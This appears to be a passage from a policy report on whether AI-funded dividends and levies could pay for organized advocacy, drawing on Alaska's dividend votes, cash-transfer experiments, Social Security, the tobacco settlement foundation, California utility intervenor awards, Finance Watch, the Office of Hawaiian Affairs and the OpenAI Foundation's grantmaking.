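| 1999: spend fund earnings on services and lower the dividend | $552,000 | Probably little | "No" won with 83% |
| 2014: repeal a tax cut for oil companies | About $330,000 | About $10 million | "No" won narrowly |
| 2020: raise taxes on large oil fields | $1.66 million | $20.94 million | "No" won |

The side with less money easily won the vote on the dividend but lost both votes on oil taxes. Three votes are too few to show that money decided the results. Many Alaskans work for oil companies or sell to them, and some voters believed that higher taxes would discourage drilling. The 2014 repeal also came close to passing, even though its opponents had 30 times as much money.

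Still, the difference between the questions probably favored the companies. In 1999 a voter could compare one check with another, but in 2014 and 2020 voters had to judge how a tax formula would affect drilling, jobs and the state budget for years. The companies could pay for experts and advertising to make their case. The 2020 tax campaign could answer them mainly because one donor, the lawyer Robin Brena, gave $1.32 million, about 80 percent of its money.

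Voters would probably reject a cut to an AI dividend in a referendum. But people who wanted stricter rules on AI, or protection from layoffs, would have to persuade recipients who were divided on both, and AI companies would have far more money to spend opposing them.

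## Whether cash payments increase political participation

James and colleagues found that larger dividends seem to increase voter turnout in Alaska, but the dividend's defenders never built a strong organization. One reply is that a yearly check is too small, and that people with real financial security would organize for themselves. This is similar to the "resource model" in political science, in which people take part in politics when they have enough money, time and skills.

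In national surveys going back to 1948, turnout was 22 percentage points higher among Americans in the top third of incomes than among those in the bottom third (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*). But richer people also tend to have more schooling and more friends who vote, so the gap cannot show whether poor people would vote more if they had more money.

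### A thousand dollars a month

The best test is an experiment in which nonprofit organizations gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month, tax-free, for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. The larger payment was assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, limited the experiment to people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. It excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidized housing, because extra income could have made them lose that help.

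Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect of cash payments on political participation or engagement. They measured turnout with official records and most other outcomes with surveys. At least 90 percent of participants answered each follow-up survey, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024).

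The payments were large enough to matter. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group. Recipients were still about $9,600 a year better off than that group, more than nine times the dividend that Sanders's fund would pay at its full 5 percent. They also had more free time, so they gained both money and time, the most important resources after skills according to the theory.

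Broockman and colleagues can rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between people with different incomes, but probably not a small one. If about half the participants voted, a simple comparison between groups of this size would have a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. Adjusting for past voting would narrow that margin, but a true rise of 2 or 3 points could still be hard to detect.

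OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to start, ran the experiment and also interviewed participants in five rounds. According to its *Key Findings*, almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political participation. People in both groups who avoided politics mostly blamed its hostility, their own disillusionment, or a lack of energy and knowledge. One recipient did start going to political events, but this was because a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic introduced her to people who went.

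An AI dividend would differ from these payments in three ways. Participants knew that the money did not come from the government, as Broockman (2024) noted, so no election could save or end it. Recipients also lived among people who got almost nothing, whereas a universal dividend would give millions of people the same income and the same reason to protect it. Finally, the payments lasted only three years, though this difference may not matter much. *The Effect of Income on Turnout*, which uses public salary and voting records for more than 570,000 people, finds that even lasting changes in income barely affect whether a person votes.

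### The Cherokee casino payments

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in western North Carolina, began to share casino profits with every adult member, regardless of income. Members had good reason to expect the payments to continue indefinitely, so they resemble a permanent dividend more closely than temporary payments do. Researchers were already following 1,420 children in the area, about a quarter of them American Indian, and Akee and colleagues later matched the children and their parents to voting records. The payments raised the average eligible household's income by about $4,700 a year in 2000 dollars, or 20 to 25 percent.

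The researchers compared the change in turnout among American Indian parents with the change among neighboring parents, who were not eligible for the payments. The children had been too young to vote before the payments began, so the researchers compared turnout among those who were 13 or 15 at the time with turnout among those who were 17. They then subtracted the difference in turnout between the same age groups among ineligible children.

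| Group | Effect on the share of elections people voted in | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All parents | −0.5 points | 1.5 |
| Parents in poorer households | −2.5 points | 2.0 |
| Children in poorer households, 13 when payments began | +12.8 points | 4.1 |
| Children in poorer households, 15 when payments began | +12.4 points | 4.3 |
| Children in better-off households, 13 when payments began | −2.3 points | 8.6 |
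| Children in better-off households, 15 when payments began | −2.2 points | 7.9 |

The estimate for all parents makes a rise of more than about 2.4 percentage points unlikely. For children from poorer households, the gain is large relative to their turnout, since the poorer half of the sample voted in only about 10 percent of the elections from 2002 to 2014. The children were not copying their parents, who had not started to vote more. Akee and colleagues suspect that the money helped children finish high school on time and develop social skills that made them more likely to vote.

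The result for the children is less secure than the result for the parents. Fewer than 300 of the children were American Indian, and the researchers split them by both age and family income. Without the split by income, the gains were 4 to 5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Theory predicted a larger effect on the poor, but the researchers chose the median income as the cutoff partly because the effect seemed to stop there.

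If an AI dividend worked the same way, today's adults would vote no more than before, and turnout would rise only once poor children grew up, which is too late to influence the rules governments are writing now. However, the study analyzed only state and federal elections. The tribal government makes the payments, so members who wanted to protect them would have voted in tribal elections.

### How Social Security created a constituency

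Older Americans became more active in politics as the government paid them more. In the 1950s, when Social Security pensions were small and many older people had none, they participated less than younger adults. By the early 1980s they voted, donated and contacted officials more. In *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of her 2003 book, the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security itself caused much of this change. It gave older people income and free time, tied their welfare to what the government did, and gave parties and interest groups an identifiable set of people to recruit.

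These causes usually operate together, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, separated the effects of income and dependence on the benefit. Richer retirees should have been the most active on every issue if income drove activity, whereas poorer retirees should have been more active on Social Security if dependence drove it. The program supplied more than 80 percent of income for the poorest two-fifths of older people and 18 percent for the richest fifth. In a 1990 survey, poorer retirees were more likely to have complained to an official about Social Security payments, but middle-income retirees were the most likely to have voted or donated with the program in mind.

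The evidence is thin because only 235 older people answered these questions, and even among the poorest, fewer than 6 percent were likely to have complained in the previous five years. Some of them may have been complaining about a missing check rather than opposing a cut. Still, poor people are rarely more active than rich ones on any economic issue, and the cash experiment also suggests that income was not the main cause.

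An AI dividend would give most people much less to defend than Social Security gives poor retirees. The $1,020 that Sanders's fund might pay would add about 5 percent to an income of $20,000. But if AI took away most people's wages and a much larger dividend replaced that income, they would depend on the dividend as poor retirees depend on Social Security.

*The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship* shows that depending on government payments isn't enough to make people politically active. People on welfare depend on them, as retirees do, but take part in politics even less than their poverty would predict. Campbell attributes this to caseworkers, who ask intrusive questions and seem free to withhold money, so recipients learn that the government does not listen to them. Retirees learn that they have a right to complain because they paid into Social Security while they worked.

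In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month without conditions. A comparison group of other unemployed people received about the same amount but could lose it if they stopped looking for work. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) uses voting records for 655 of the recipients. Their turnout in the April 2017 local elections was 2.9 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 36 percent. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the true effect could be anything from zero to about 6 points.

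The gain appeared among recipients who stayed unemployed and so got little or no extra money. It did not appear among those who found jobs and kept the payment on top of their wages, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain. Recipients also reported more trust in politicians and a stronger sense that they could influence society. Freedom from conditions seems to have mattered more than income. A dividend could have a similar effect on people whose conditional benefits it replaced, but workers who have never dealt with an unemployment office have no such conditions to be freed from.

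The Finnish and American experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the American one could have missed a 3-point effect on turnout. Araújo found a rise of about that size from Renda Básica de Cidadania, a large basic income program in Brazil, where recipients gained both money and a benefit from the state. But raising turnout by a few points is very different from creating an organization that can write a bill or sue a company.

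### Who asks people to take part

Parties and interest groups were a large part of the reason retirees became a political force. In most of the population, American parties contact richer people more often than poorer ones. Campbell found that among older people in 1996, parties contacted the poor about as often as the rich, and those with middle incomes most often. About half of older Americans belonged to AARP, which lobbies for retirees and attracts members with insurance and discounts, which are selective incentives in Olson's sense. Its members were richer and better educated than other older people, but poorer retirees could hear about politics at senior centers and subsidized meal programs, many of them government-run.

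A 1960s study that Campbell cites found that 68 percent of members of old-age welfare clubs thought older people should organize to demand their rights, compared with 39 percent of nonmembers. But people who already held that view may have been more likely to join. None of this evidence isolates the effect of recruitment as cleanly as the cash experiment isolates the effect of income, so we can only guess how much recruitment contributed.

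Organized retirees showed their political power in 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed to cut benefits for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases. Older people flooded Congress with letters and the proposals soon failed, according to Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. But in 1983 Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, began to tax some benefits, and raised the retirement age for younger workers.

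Alaskans have lost far more of their dividend than retirees have of Social Security, but they depend on it less and have no group like AARP to defend it. The law also favors retirees, because Social Security pays automatically unless Congress acts. A permanent AI dividend would be safer with the same legal protection. But because everyone would receive it, its recipients would not be a separate group for parties and organizers to court, as retirees are.

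### Whether payments calm political demands

The 2019 Windfall Clause paper suggests that cash could make people demand less. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if people kept their standard of living after losing their jobs to AI, there would be less popular pressure for "drastic responses" to the new economy. They count this as a benefit, because a destabilizing reaction could threaten the growth that makes everyone richer.

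The paper does not define a drastic response. The phrase could mean riots, which most people would be glad to avoid, but an AI company might also apply it to Sanders's bill. Several of the studies the paper cites concern unemployment, instability and terrorism, largely in poorer countries, so they are weak evidence about whether a dividend would stop Americans from striking or lobbying. Biais and Perotti's *Machiavellian Privatization* (2002), which the paper also cites, is more relevant. In its theoretical model, a government sells cheap shares to middle-income voters, who then turn against redistribution that would make their shares less valuable. A dividend tied to AI profits could have the same effect without making anyone apathetic.

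The cash experiment showed little sign that the payments made recipients politically calmer. Their policy preferences, trust in government and support for democracy hardly changed. They felt slightly warmer toward their state's governor, which OpenResearch attributes to a better mood, and some came to see work as more important. In Finland, recipients trusted parliament more and were somewhat more likely to vote, so people can become more content without withdrawing from politics.

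But O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind people whose livelihoods have collapsed, and neither experiment took place during mass unemployment caused by AI. In those conditions, a dividend that covered the rent might well keep people from protesting. It would not give a nurse any say over how her hospital uses AI, or help a dismissed clerk challenge the software that rejected his job application. If most other people felt secure, the nurse and the clerk would have a harder time finding allies, and would have a greater need for an organization whose staff could keep working on their cases after the public lost interest.

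## Levies, settlements and land revenue that have paid for advocacy

Governments have several times required an industry to pay for organizations that argue on other people's behalf, or used revenue from a public resource to do so. The four cases below began between 1980 and 2011, long enough ago to show where such funding tends to run short.

| Case | Source of the money | Who is in charge | Main limit on advocacy |
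|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Initiative, United States | Tobacco companies, under a 1998 settlement | State officials and health experts | No lobbying and no "vilification" |
| Intervenor compensation, California | Utility customers, through their bills | A state commission, which rules on every claim | Covers only work on utility cases |
| Finance Watch, European Union | EU grants, foundations and members | A board that its members elect | Grants need regular renewal |
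| Office of Hawaiian Affairs | State land revenue and its own investments | Nine trustees elected by Hawaii's voters | Few, but legislators set its main income |

### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the big tobacco companies. Most of the money went to the states, but the companies also had to finance a new national foundation to discourage young people from smoking. It began in 1999, soon became the American Legacy Foundation, and has been called Truth Initiative since 2015.

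The settlement gave the foundation eleven directors (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). National associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each choose two, and those six choose five experts, mostly in medicine and public health. The companies have no seat, but the settlement restricts how the foundation can use their money. The foundation may not lobby or take sides on candidates and ballot measures, so it can tell teenagers that cigarettes kill but cannot campaign for a higher cigarette tax. Its main education fund also may not pay for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person, company or government agency.

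The companies soon tested these limits. Cheryl Healton, the foundation's president, described the early disputes under oath in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton* (2005). When the foundation launched its "truth" advertisements in February 2000, Philip Morris accused it of breaking the settlement and threatened to stop paying. The new board narrowly voted to take the advertisements off the air, then put them back a few weeks later.

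Healton and her colleagues feared that they had no right to sue for the money because the foundation was not a party to the settlement. The attorneys general were parties, and two of them sat on the foundation's board. In March 2000 the chair of their tobacco committee wrote that the companies owed the payments even if the foundation had broken the rules, and that she was ready to enforce payment. When Lorillard, another tobacco company, tried in 2003 to have its payment held in escrow, the committee's next chair threatened legal action and Lorillard paid in full.

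Lorillard had already sued the foundation in February 2002, in a case that could have shut it down, according to Chief Marketer's *'Truth' Campaign Wins Court Appeal* (2006). The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the company wanted a judge to cut off the foundation's funding. One advertisement Lorillard complained about was a recorded phone call in which a dog walker offers to sell the company his dogs' urine because it contains urea, as cigarettes do.

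The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. The settlement did not define "vilification", so the judges used dictionaries to define it as a denunciation that is both unfounded and abusive or slanderous. The dog walker did not vilify anyone by that definition, because he was polite and what he said about urea was true. But the judges also held that Lorillard had the right to sue the foundation for breaking the settlement. The companies could therefore sue over its advertisements, while the foundation had to rely on the attorneys general to get its money. The foundation had hundreds of millions of dollars in reserve and could afford a case that lasted more than four years, but a small group might have dropped the advertisements instead.

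Lorillard lost, but the foundation's main income had ended three years earlier because of a different part of the settlement. The companies had to pay $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years, before adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales. From 2004 they would owe another $300 million a year indefinitely, but only if the companies in the settlement had sold at least 99.05 percent of the country's cigarettes in the previous year. Companies outside the settlement didn't have to pay for it, so they could charge less, and they soon passed the roughly 1 percent of sales needed to end the payments.

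The states protected their own money much better. If the participating companies' market share fell five percentage points from its 1997 level, the states' yearly payments could fall by 9 percent, and a state could avoid this cut by passing and enforcing a law that imposed similar costs on companies outside the settlement. The same five-point fall would cost the foundation its entire $300 million. Healton called the condition a loophole. AI companies that signed a Windfall Clause could reasonably ask for a similar condition, because rivals that had not signed would have lower costs.

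Smaller payments of $25 million a year continued until 2008. The foundation survived because it had saved about half of its income from the start, according to Youth Today, a newspaper for youth workers. By June 2008 the foundation had $1.156 billion.

### Whether the advertisements worked

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, used yearly surveys of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12. They compared television markets where the 'truth' campaign had run more advertisements with markets where it had run fewer. The share of students who smoked fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22 percent of this fall, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, to the campaign.

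A second study, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), analyzed yearly interviews with the same 8,904 adolescents and estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people from trying cigarettes by the end of 2004. A large increase in exposure to the advertisements was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke.

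The evidence would be stronger if the foundation had first run the campaign in randomly chosen regions. Healton considered this, but a similar state campaign, running in Florida since 1998, had produced such good results that she and her colleagues thought it unethical to withhold the advertisements from a control group. The studies therefore rely on differences between television markets. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for differences in income, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but something they did not measure could still explain part of the effect. Healton also co-wrote the 2005 study. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates social programs, lists the campaign as "promising" and advises some caution about the estimates.

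The benefit may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which uses national data from 2002 to 2017, finds no evidence that students who saw more of the television advertisements in 12th grade were less likely to start smoking by 19 or 20. People who have not started by 12th grade may be hard to influence further, and many young people were watching less television by then.

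Philip Morris ran its own prevention campaign at the same time, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* reports that the foundation's advertisements strengthened antismoking beliefs among both high-risk and low-risk teenagers, while the company's did so only among those at low risk. Healton testified that the foundation's surveys had linked the company's advertisements to a greater intention to smoke, and that the company's campaign went off the air shortly after the foundation released its findings. The foundation built its campaign on the industry's deceptions, a subject that a tobacco company would be unlikely to choose.

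The foundation probably reduced youth smoking by a useful amount, at least for a few years, using some of the tobacco industry's money. Its success is weaker evidence for funding organized representation this way, because the foundation ran a public education campaign and had to stay out of lawmaking.

### Paying for arguments in California utility cases

California pays groups to take part in the cases that set the price of electricity, gas and water. A utility sends lawyers and engineers to these cases and recovers much of the cost from its customers, while an individual customer has only a few dollars at stake. State law has let consumer groups claim their costs since the 1980s. A group qualifies as facing financial hardship if its members' individual stakes are small compared with the cost of taking part effectively, which is close to Olson's description of a latent group.

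The group must also have made a "substantial contribution" to the California Public Utilities Commission's decision. For example, the Utility Consumers' Action Network (UCAN), a San Diego group, received an award for its work in a case about how the commission should measure whether people can afford their utility bills.

1. On November 8, 2018, less than a month after the first conference in the case, UCAN gave notice that it would claim compensation.
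2. In May 2019 a judge at the commission ruled that it represented customers and met the hardship test.
3. UCAN filed comments that fed into two decisions, one in August 2022 and another in December 2025.
4. On February 20, 2026, the 60th and last day for claims after the final decision, it asked for $110,532.50.
5. The commission checked each claimed contribution against the text of its own decisions, and on August 13 it awarded $93,027.26, or 84 percent.

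The utility in a case normally has 30 days to pay an award, and it recovers the money through customers' bills. When a case covers whole industries, as this one did, the commission can pay from a fund that customers finance through utility fees. Either way, the $93,027 award comes to less than a cent per California household, which is too little to collect through donations.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Utility Consumer's Action Network* (2026) also shows that a group can be paid for an argument the commission rejects. The commission agreed with UCAN that utilities should compare their rates with inflation. It rejected UCAN's proposal to count sewer charges in the measure of affordability, but still accepted the proposal as a contribution because UCAN had helped it clarify its position. If the commission paid only for winning arguments,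 groups would have a reason to argue for whatever the commissioners already believed.

The sums at stake can be far larger than the awards. In April 2026 another group, The Utility Reform Network, received its full claim of $246,912.50 for its work on a case about wildfire prevention costs. Pacific Gas and Electric had spent $349 million on extra tree and brush clearance, and the commission refused to let it charge customers for $217 million of that, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026). The company has roughly 5.5 million electricity accounts, so the decision saved about $39 per account and the award cost about 4.5 cents. The group can't take credit for the whole saving, because the commission's own consumer advocates usually take part in such cases. But even if the group was responsible for only 1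 percent of it, that share was almost nine times the award.

The California Public Utilities Commission sometimes awards less than advocates claim. In the affordability case, Small Business Utility Advocates asked for $78,513.63 and received $65,340.13, according to the commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates* (2026). In a May decision on how quickly utilities connect new customers, the commission awarded The Utility Reform Network all of the $289,380 it had claimed.

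The program has lasted about forty years, and its main weakness is that it pays late. UCAN waited four years to be paid for its work on the 2022 decision, although some of the delay was probably by choice, since it had claimed separately for an earlier decision in the same case. A new group with no savings could not wait that long or risk losing a sixth of its claim. Like the government agencies in Walker's survey, the program is better at sustaining established organizations than at starting new ones.

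It also pays only for work on the commission's cases and on appeals from them, not for advertising, organizing tenants or lobbying the state legislature to change utility law. An AI version would need a regulator that decided specific cases in public, such as whether a hospital may use a particular system to ration care. Where companies make such decisions privately, a group would have no case to join.

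### Finance Watch and the quarrel over EU grants

After the 2008 financial crisis, European politicians tried a more direct way to balance lobbying. Twenty-two members of the European Parliament who worked on financial rules complained in 2010 that they heard almost entirely from banks and investment firms, and called for an independent group to answer the industry. Finance Watch opened in Brussels the next year. Consumer groups, unions, other nonprofits and individual experts belong to it and elect its board. It takes no money from the financial industry or political parties.

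The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages most EU spending, began giving Finance Watch grants soon after the group opened. A 2017 regulation made up to €6 million available to Finance Watch and a similar group, Better Finance, through the end of 2020. The EU would pay at most 60 percent of the cost of the work, so the groups also had to find other funders. Finance Watch now gets much of its income from private foundations.

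The €6 million, spread over less than four years, came to about €1.6 million a year for the two groups combined. In 2014 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, estimated that the financial industry spent more than €120 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. The EU's funding was therefore a little over 1 percent of the industry's estimated spending. A few experts can't attend every meeting, but if they can read a draft law closely, they may be more useful to a legislator than their share of the spending suggests.

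Finance Watch's record is mixed. It campaigned for limits on speculation in commodities such as wheat and oil. The EU adopted limits in 2014 and loosened them in 2021. Finance Watch also wanted large banks to separate their trading from ordinary banking. The Commission proposed a law on this in 2014 but withdrew it in 2017 after governments and Parliament failed to agree. Other groups also campaigned for both measures, so Finance Watch's contribution to the commodity limits is hard to judge.

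The EU also gives grants to groups in other fields. In January 2025, conservative members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of paying environmental groups to lobby them. These groups' grants came from LIFE, an environmental program, not from the budget that supported Finance Watch. The grants helped cover running costs, but each group had attached a yearly work plan, and some plans listed efforts to influence particular legislation or legislators. The budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, conceded that it had been inappropriate for Commission departments to make agreements that obliged groups to lobby members of Parliament.

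Both sides had a point. The groups had openly said they would try to influence policy, and a grant that forbade this would be useless for representation. But legislators can fairly object if officials who want a law passed pay someone else to lobby them for it. The detailed plans made this problem worse. Officials wanted to know what public money was paying for, but the more precisely a plan described the lobbying, the more that lobbying looked like the Commission's own.

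In April 2025 the EU's auditors said the published information about grants to nonprofits was unreliable and incomplete. That June, conservative and far-right parties in Parliament pushed through a working group to examine the grants. In July the Commission proposed a long-term budget, starting in 2028, that would end LIFE as a separate program. The argument continued into 2026 as governments and Parliament negotiated that budget.

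None of this required proof that a group had broken its grant agreement. Parliament had moved to the right in the 2024 election, and groups that needed new grants every few years had to deal with the new majority. Legislators had come up with the idea for Finance Watch because they wanted to hear from the other side, but later legislators were free to stop supporting it.

### The Office of Hawaiian Affairs

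Hawaii's constitution guarantees that the Office of Hawaiian Affairs (OHA) will exist, but does not guarantee it a particular amount of money. Voters added OHA to the constitution in 1978, and it opened in 1980 to improve the lives of Native Hawaiians. Part of its income comes from more than a million acres that once belonged to the Hawaiian Kingdom's crown and government. The United States took control of this land when it annexed Hawaii in 1898, and gave most of it to the new state in 1959 to hold in trust. One of the trust's five purposes is to better the conditions of Native Hawaiians.

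OHA is a state agency, but it is unusually free to oppose the state. Its governing law lists advocacy among its purposes, along with assessing how other agencies treat Native Hawaiians. OHA sends its own bills to the legislature every year and has sued the state several times. In one case it tried to stop the state from selling trust land until Native Hawaiians' claims to that land had been settled. OHA won in Hawaii's highest court in 2008 and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court the next year. But the legislature then required two-thirds of each house to approve such a sale, which gave OHA much of the protection it had wanted.

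Nine trustees run the office. At first only Native Hawaiians could vote for them. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination in voting, and every registered voter in Hawaii can now vote for trustees. Native Hawaiians are roughly a fifth of the population, so most of the people who can vote a trustee out are not in the group the trustee is supposed to represent. An AI fund for the whole public would not have this problem, but a fund for displaced workers might if everyone could vote on who ran it.

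A 1980 law promised the Office of Hawaiian Affairs (OHA) 20 percent of the revenue from the trust land. The state and OHA have argued ever since about which revenue counts, for example, whether to include income from airports and hospitals built on the land. In 1987 Hawaii's Supreme Court declined to settle the question and left it to politicians. Legislators tried to define the revenue in 1990, but the court ruled in 2001 that a conflict with federal law had invalidated their law. Payments then stopped until 2003.

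In 2006 Hawaii's legislature set the Office of Hawaiian Affairs' (OHA) income from public trust land at $15.1 million a year. OHA later calculated that a fifth of all the land's receipts, the share named in law, would be almost $79 million a year. In 2022 the legislature raised the yearly amount to $21.5 million and added a single payment of $64 million for earlier years, but the yearly amount was still only about 27 percent of what OHA thought it was owed. Alaska's legislators have also paid smaller dividends than the formula in state law provides.

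OHA has been able to keep operating during these disputes because it has its own assets. It has an investment fund worth several hundred million dollars, and in 2012 the state gave it waterfront land in Honolulu, valued at about $200 million, to settle part of its claim. In 2018 the state auditor criticized OHA's trustees for giving out more money in discretionary awards than through competitive grants.

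### What made the money last

Florida's antismoking campaign had better evidence behind it than most public programs and was not subject to the vilification clause, but legislators could change its budget every year. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media* reports that they cut the budget from $78 million to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and to $1 million by 2003. The national foundation lost its main income that year but could still spend more than $100 million two decades later.

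Part of the difference was a legal claim that somebody powerful was willing to enforce. Within days, Lorillard gave up trying to withhold money because the attorneys general threatened to take it to court. California law entitles consumer groups to payment if they meet its conditions. OHA also had a claim, but the courts would not decide how much it was worth, so OHA had to ask for money from the legislators whose policies it criticized. An organization that depends on an AI levy should therefore have the right to sue for a definite sum.

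The size of the sum also matters less if payments cannot stop all at once. The foundation would have been far better off under the states' terms, which reduced payments gradually, than under its own 99.05 percent condition. A fund could promise its recipients an inflation-adjusted minimum payment and let only the amount above it depend on AI companies' profits or market share.

Savings gave both the foundation and OHA time to survive a hostile decision. A fund that spends 4 percent of its value a year can usually last a very long time, so $2.5 billion could support $100 million of advocacy a year. The $2.5 billion is about 5 percent of the almost $50 billion in shares that Anthropic plans to give to its own fund. If Congress reserved 1 percent of the payout from Sanders's fund for advocacy and saved the first year's $3.5 billion, that money could support $140 million a year even if the next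 Congress ended the program. The companies' shares would have to be sold soon and the money invested more widely, or the advocates would still depend on the industry.

An endowment will eventually run out if its owner keeps spending more than it brings in. According to Truth Initiative's *Financial Report* (2025), the foundation spent $106.7 million in the year to June 2025 and earned $58.9 million from investments and about $20 million from other sources. Its net assets fell to $576 million. If it continued to draw about $90 million a year and earned 7 percent, the money would last about nine years. Spending down the endowment may be sensible, since a foundation that exists to end youth smoking has little reason to continue after achieving that.

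In these cases, the groups with the most secure money had the least freedom to speak. The foundation could not lobby at all, and California's groups are paid only for arguments that a commission has agreed to hear. Finance Watch and OHA can try to change the law, but both have needed repeated approval from lawmakers. This is because a legislator has more reason to resent a group that lobbies against his bill than one that makes advertisements for teenagers. Groups that are free to lobby therefore need an endowment more than the others do, and they will probably have to get it at the beginning, while the people who set up the fund are still in power.

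Secure funding can also weaken accountability. Youth Today found that the foundation president's salary more than doubled, from about $247,000 in 2000 to $570,000 in 2008, as spending on the foundation's mission fell. The foundation also bought two office buildings in Washington and sponsored galas at the Kennedy Center. It defended the salary as typical for a large foundation, which may be true, but no members or donors could insist on a lower one. Elections are one remedy, used at OHA and at bodies such as the Austrian Chamber of Labour, which workers finance through a compulsory levy. Another is to give each group enough money for perhaps ten years instead of forever, so that it can outlast one hostile legislature but eventually has to persuade somebody that it is still worth funding.

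## What AI companies' grant programs fund now

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the nearest existing thing to an AI windfall fund, so an advocacy group that wanted an endowment from an AI company would naturally start there. At the end of 2025 the foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity. It has given some money to small nonprofits that provide services, arts and local news, but very little to groups that organize people or press for new laws.

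### A $167 billion foundation

The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. That October, OpenAI's restructuring gave it a stake of about 26 percent in the company. Its tax filing values the stake at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

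The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025 percent of what it owned at the end of the year. That percentage is a poor measure of its generosity because it had owned its stake in OpenAI for only about two months. But the nonprofit had not been an active grantmaker before then either. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business, and that it granted $7.6 million in 2024.

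In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. A billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. Because the foundation is a public charity, it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which in this case would be $8.35 billion. It has also pledged $25 billion, with no set date, for health and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI.

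The foundation's slow start has ordinary reasons. Nearly all of its wealth is in one company, so it would have to sell shares to give much more, and in March it was still looking for an executive director. If it gave 5 percent a year and reserved 1 percent of that for organized representation, groups would get about $83.5 million a year, twice what the foundation gave to all recipients in 2025.

The foundation owns a minority of OpenAI's shares but controls the company because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. The two boards overlap heavily. Bret Taylor chairs both, according to Observer (2026), and when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince later joined "OpenAI's boards", according to a headline on the OpenAI Foundation's website. In September 2026, the AI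 safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

The people responsible for OpenAI's success also oversee the money that could pay its critics. A law that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $16.7 billion, about 400 times its grants for 2025. The foundation's legal purpose is to benefit humanity, and it may still decide that a particular law does so. But a director who sits on both boards would have to weigh that purpose against a very large loss. Under the Windfall Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, an outside distributor could avoid this conflict, at least if the company paid it in cash.

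Because the foundation controls OpenAI, its directors could order the company to delay a model or change how it treats users without first persuading a legislature, a power no grant can provide. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP, thinks that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity matters as much as what the nonprofit does with its wealth. But a union or tenants' group can't make the directors use their control this way, and would probably have to rely on the state attorneys general who oversee the charity.

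### What the Nonprofit Commission recommended

OpenAI asked for outside advice on its giving in April 2025, while it was still negotiating its restructuring with regulators. The five-member commission it set up included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the farm workers' union with Cesar Chavez, and Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors. Over three months, the commission heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations, largely in California. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the members spoke to OpenAI's senior researchers but chose to have no contact with Altman to stay independent.

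The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) delivered its report in July. Much of it is vague, with many pages about "civic architecture" and "narrative infrastructure", but some proposals come close to what a fund for organized representation would do. The commission wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to invest in community organizing, labor groups and "public-interest AI advocacy", so that people outside the industry could contest how companies use AI. One participant in a session in California's Inland Empire said the nonprofit's job was "to shift the center of power". The commission also suggested paying for state and local advocacy networks and an emergency fund for organizations whose donors had withdrawn.

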